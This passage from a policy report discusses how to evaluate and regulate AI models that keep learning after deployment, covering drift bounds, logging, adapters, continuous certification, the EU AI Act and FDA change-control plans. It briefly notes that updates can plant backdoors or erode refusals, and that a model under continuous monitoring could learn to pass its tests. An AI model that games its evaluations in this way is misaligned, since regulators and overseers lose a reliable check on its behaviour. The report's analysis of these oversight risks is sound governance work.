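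The Initiative makes four proposals, which it says are not yet fully developed. The first is drift bounds, which would require a new evaluation once a model differs too much from the version evaluators tested. The size of the weight change is easy to calculate but is a poor guide to behaviour, because a small change in one direction can create a backdoor. Measuring behaviour works better, but random variation causes false alarms. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and the operator tries 500 new ones after each update. If an alarm goes off whenever the rate is more than one point higher, chance alone will trigger it in nearly 5% of checks, or about 80 times a year with updates every five hours. Testing more requests would reduce false alarms. The operator also has to compare each version with the one evaluators tested, because 20 rises of half a point would otherwise add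 up to ten points without an alarm.

An operator can log the user data that updates a model and save the resulting weights, which would let an investigator reconstruct the model. The investigator would still have to interpret what the model learned from the data. In the case where customers' ratings caused the mortgage advice, a perfect log would contain thousands of ratings but no statement of the rule the model learned.

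The Initiative also proposes keeping the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour fixed and letting only other parts learn. Experiments by Feng and colleagues suggest that this isn't enough. They trained only an adapter on top of fixed base weights, and refusals still weakened. The base weights still contained everything the model had learned about refusing, but the adapter changed how the whole model behaved. Keeping the adapter separate does make recovery easy, since the operator can detach it.

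Under continuous certification, regulators would monitor a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. The Initiative warns that the model could learn from the tests and get better at passing them. Operators can prevent this by testing a copy of the weights and keeping the test conversations out of the training data. A service that has a separate adapter for every customer is harder to audit, because regulators could test only a sample of the adapters.

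The Initiative hopes that interpretability tools will eventually show whether the mechanisms behind refusals survive each update. Checking 50 known features would take much less work than trying every kind of harmful request. But the method works only if researchers have found all the relevant features and an update can't change behaviour without changing those features.

For now, few models need these measures. The Initiative itself says that learning in use hasn't reached frontier models at scale and may be some way off. Most deployed models are still frozen, and the experimental ones that reset after each input return to the weights that evaluators tested. Even Cursor, which releases new versions much faster, still trains, freezes and evaluates each one before deploying it.

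This reply is convincing for a company's own automated tests, which can fit into a five-hour cycle, but less so for outside evaluations. By the end of a two-week study by independent experts, the model would be about 67 versions past the one they started with. Resets leave a different gap, because evaluators tested the starting weights, while users get answers from weights that have also trained on the users' own text.

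A few harmless-looking facts in a prompt can change a frozen model's persona, and Neumann and colleagues note that providers often rewrite system prompts at short notice to fix problems. An evaluation report should therefore name the model and the system prompt, adapters and memory settings it was tested with. If the operator changes the prompt, adapters or memory settings, the results may be out of date even though the model's own weights are the same.

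### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A bank assistant that only explains mortgages probably isn't high-risk, but one that assesses whether a customer can borrow might be.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their designs change significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The rule doesn't specify whether a year of small weight updates counts as a significant design change.

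*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in logs that help to identify risks and substantial modifications and to monitor the system in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for certain biometric systems, and it doesn't mention adapters, weight versions or source texts. Regulators might still find a log without adapter identifiers inadequate, because it could hardly help anyone identify a modification made through an adapter. But nothing in the article clearly requires the bank to keep the memo.

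A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. After such a change, the system needs a new assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. (The Commission's page doesn't yet include the July 2026 amendments.) The Commission's *Article 15* adds that providers of such systems must reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

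*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), interprets the exception narrowly. Learning from users can qualify only while its effects stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. CERRE also suggests that official guidance, which is still to come, should treat new system prompts that unlock new capabilities as changes that may alter a system's risks. One weakness of the scheme is that providers choose how broadly to define the original assessment. A vague plan to "improve answers from customer feedback" might cover almost any change, so assessors would need to insist on measurable limits.

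Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after release. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The amendments also allow the EU's AI Office to order companies it supervises to retain data and documents it needs to check compliance, although such an order can't recover a checkpoint that the company has already deleted.

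The United States can already approve some changes to medical devices in advance. Congress authorised this in 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published final guidance for devices with AI in December 2024. In a "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

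This approach suits a device with one task and a clear measure of success, such as how many tumours it detects. A general assistant has no single measure of success, so its plan would need separate limits for refusals, accuracy and many other behaviours.

A planned change to one AI system can also cause problems in another. CERRE gives the hypothetical example of a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide when to warn staff that the patient is getting worse. The first system's manufacturer updates it under an approved plan, and its estimates improve. But the second system was set up for the old estimates, so its warnings may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it.
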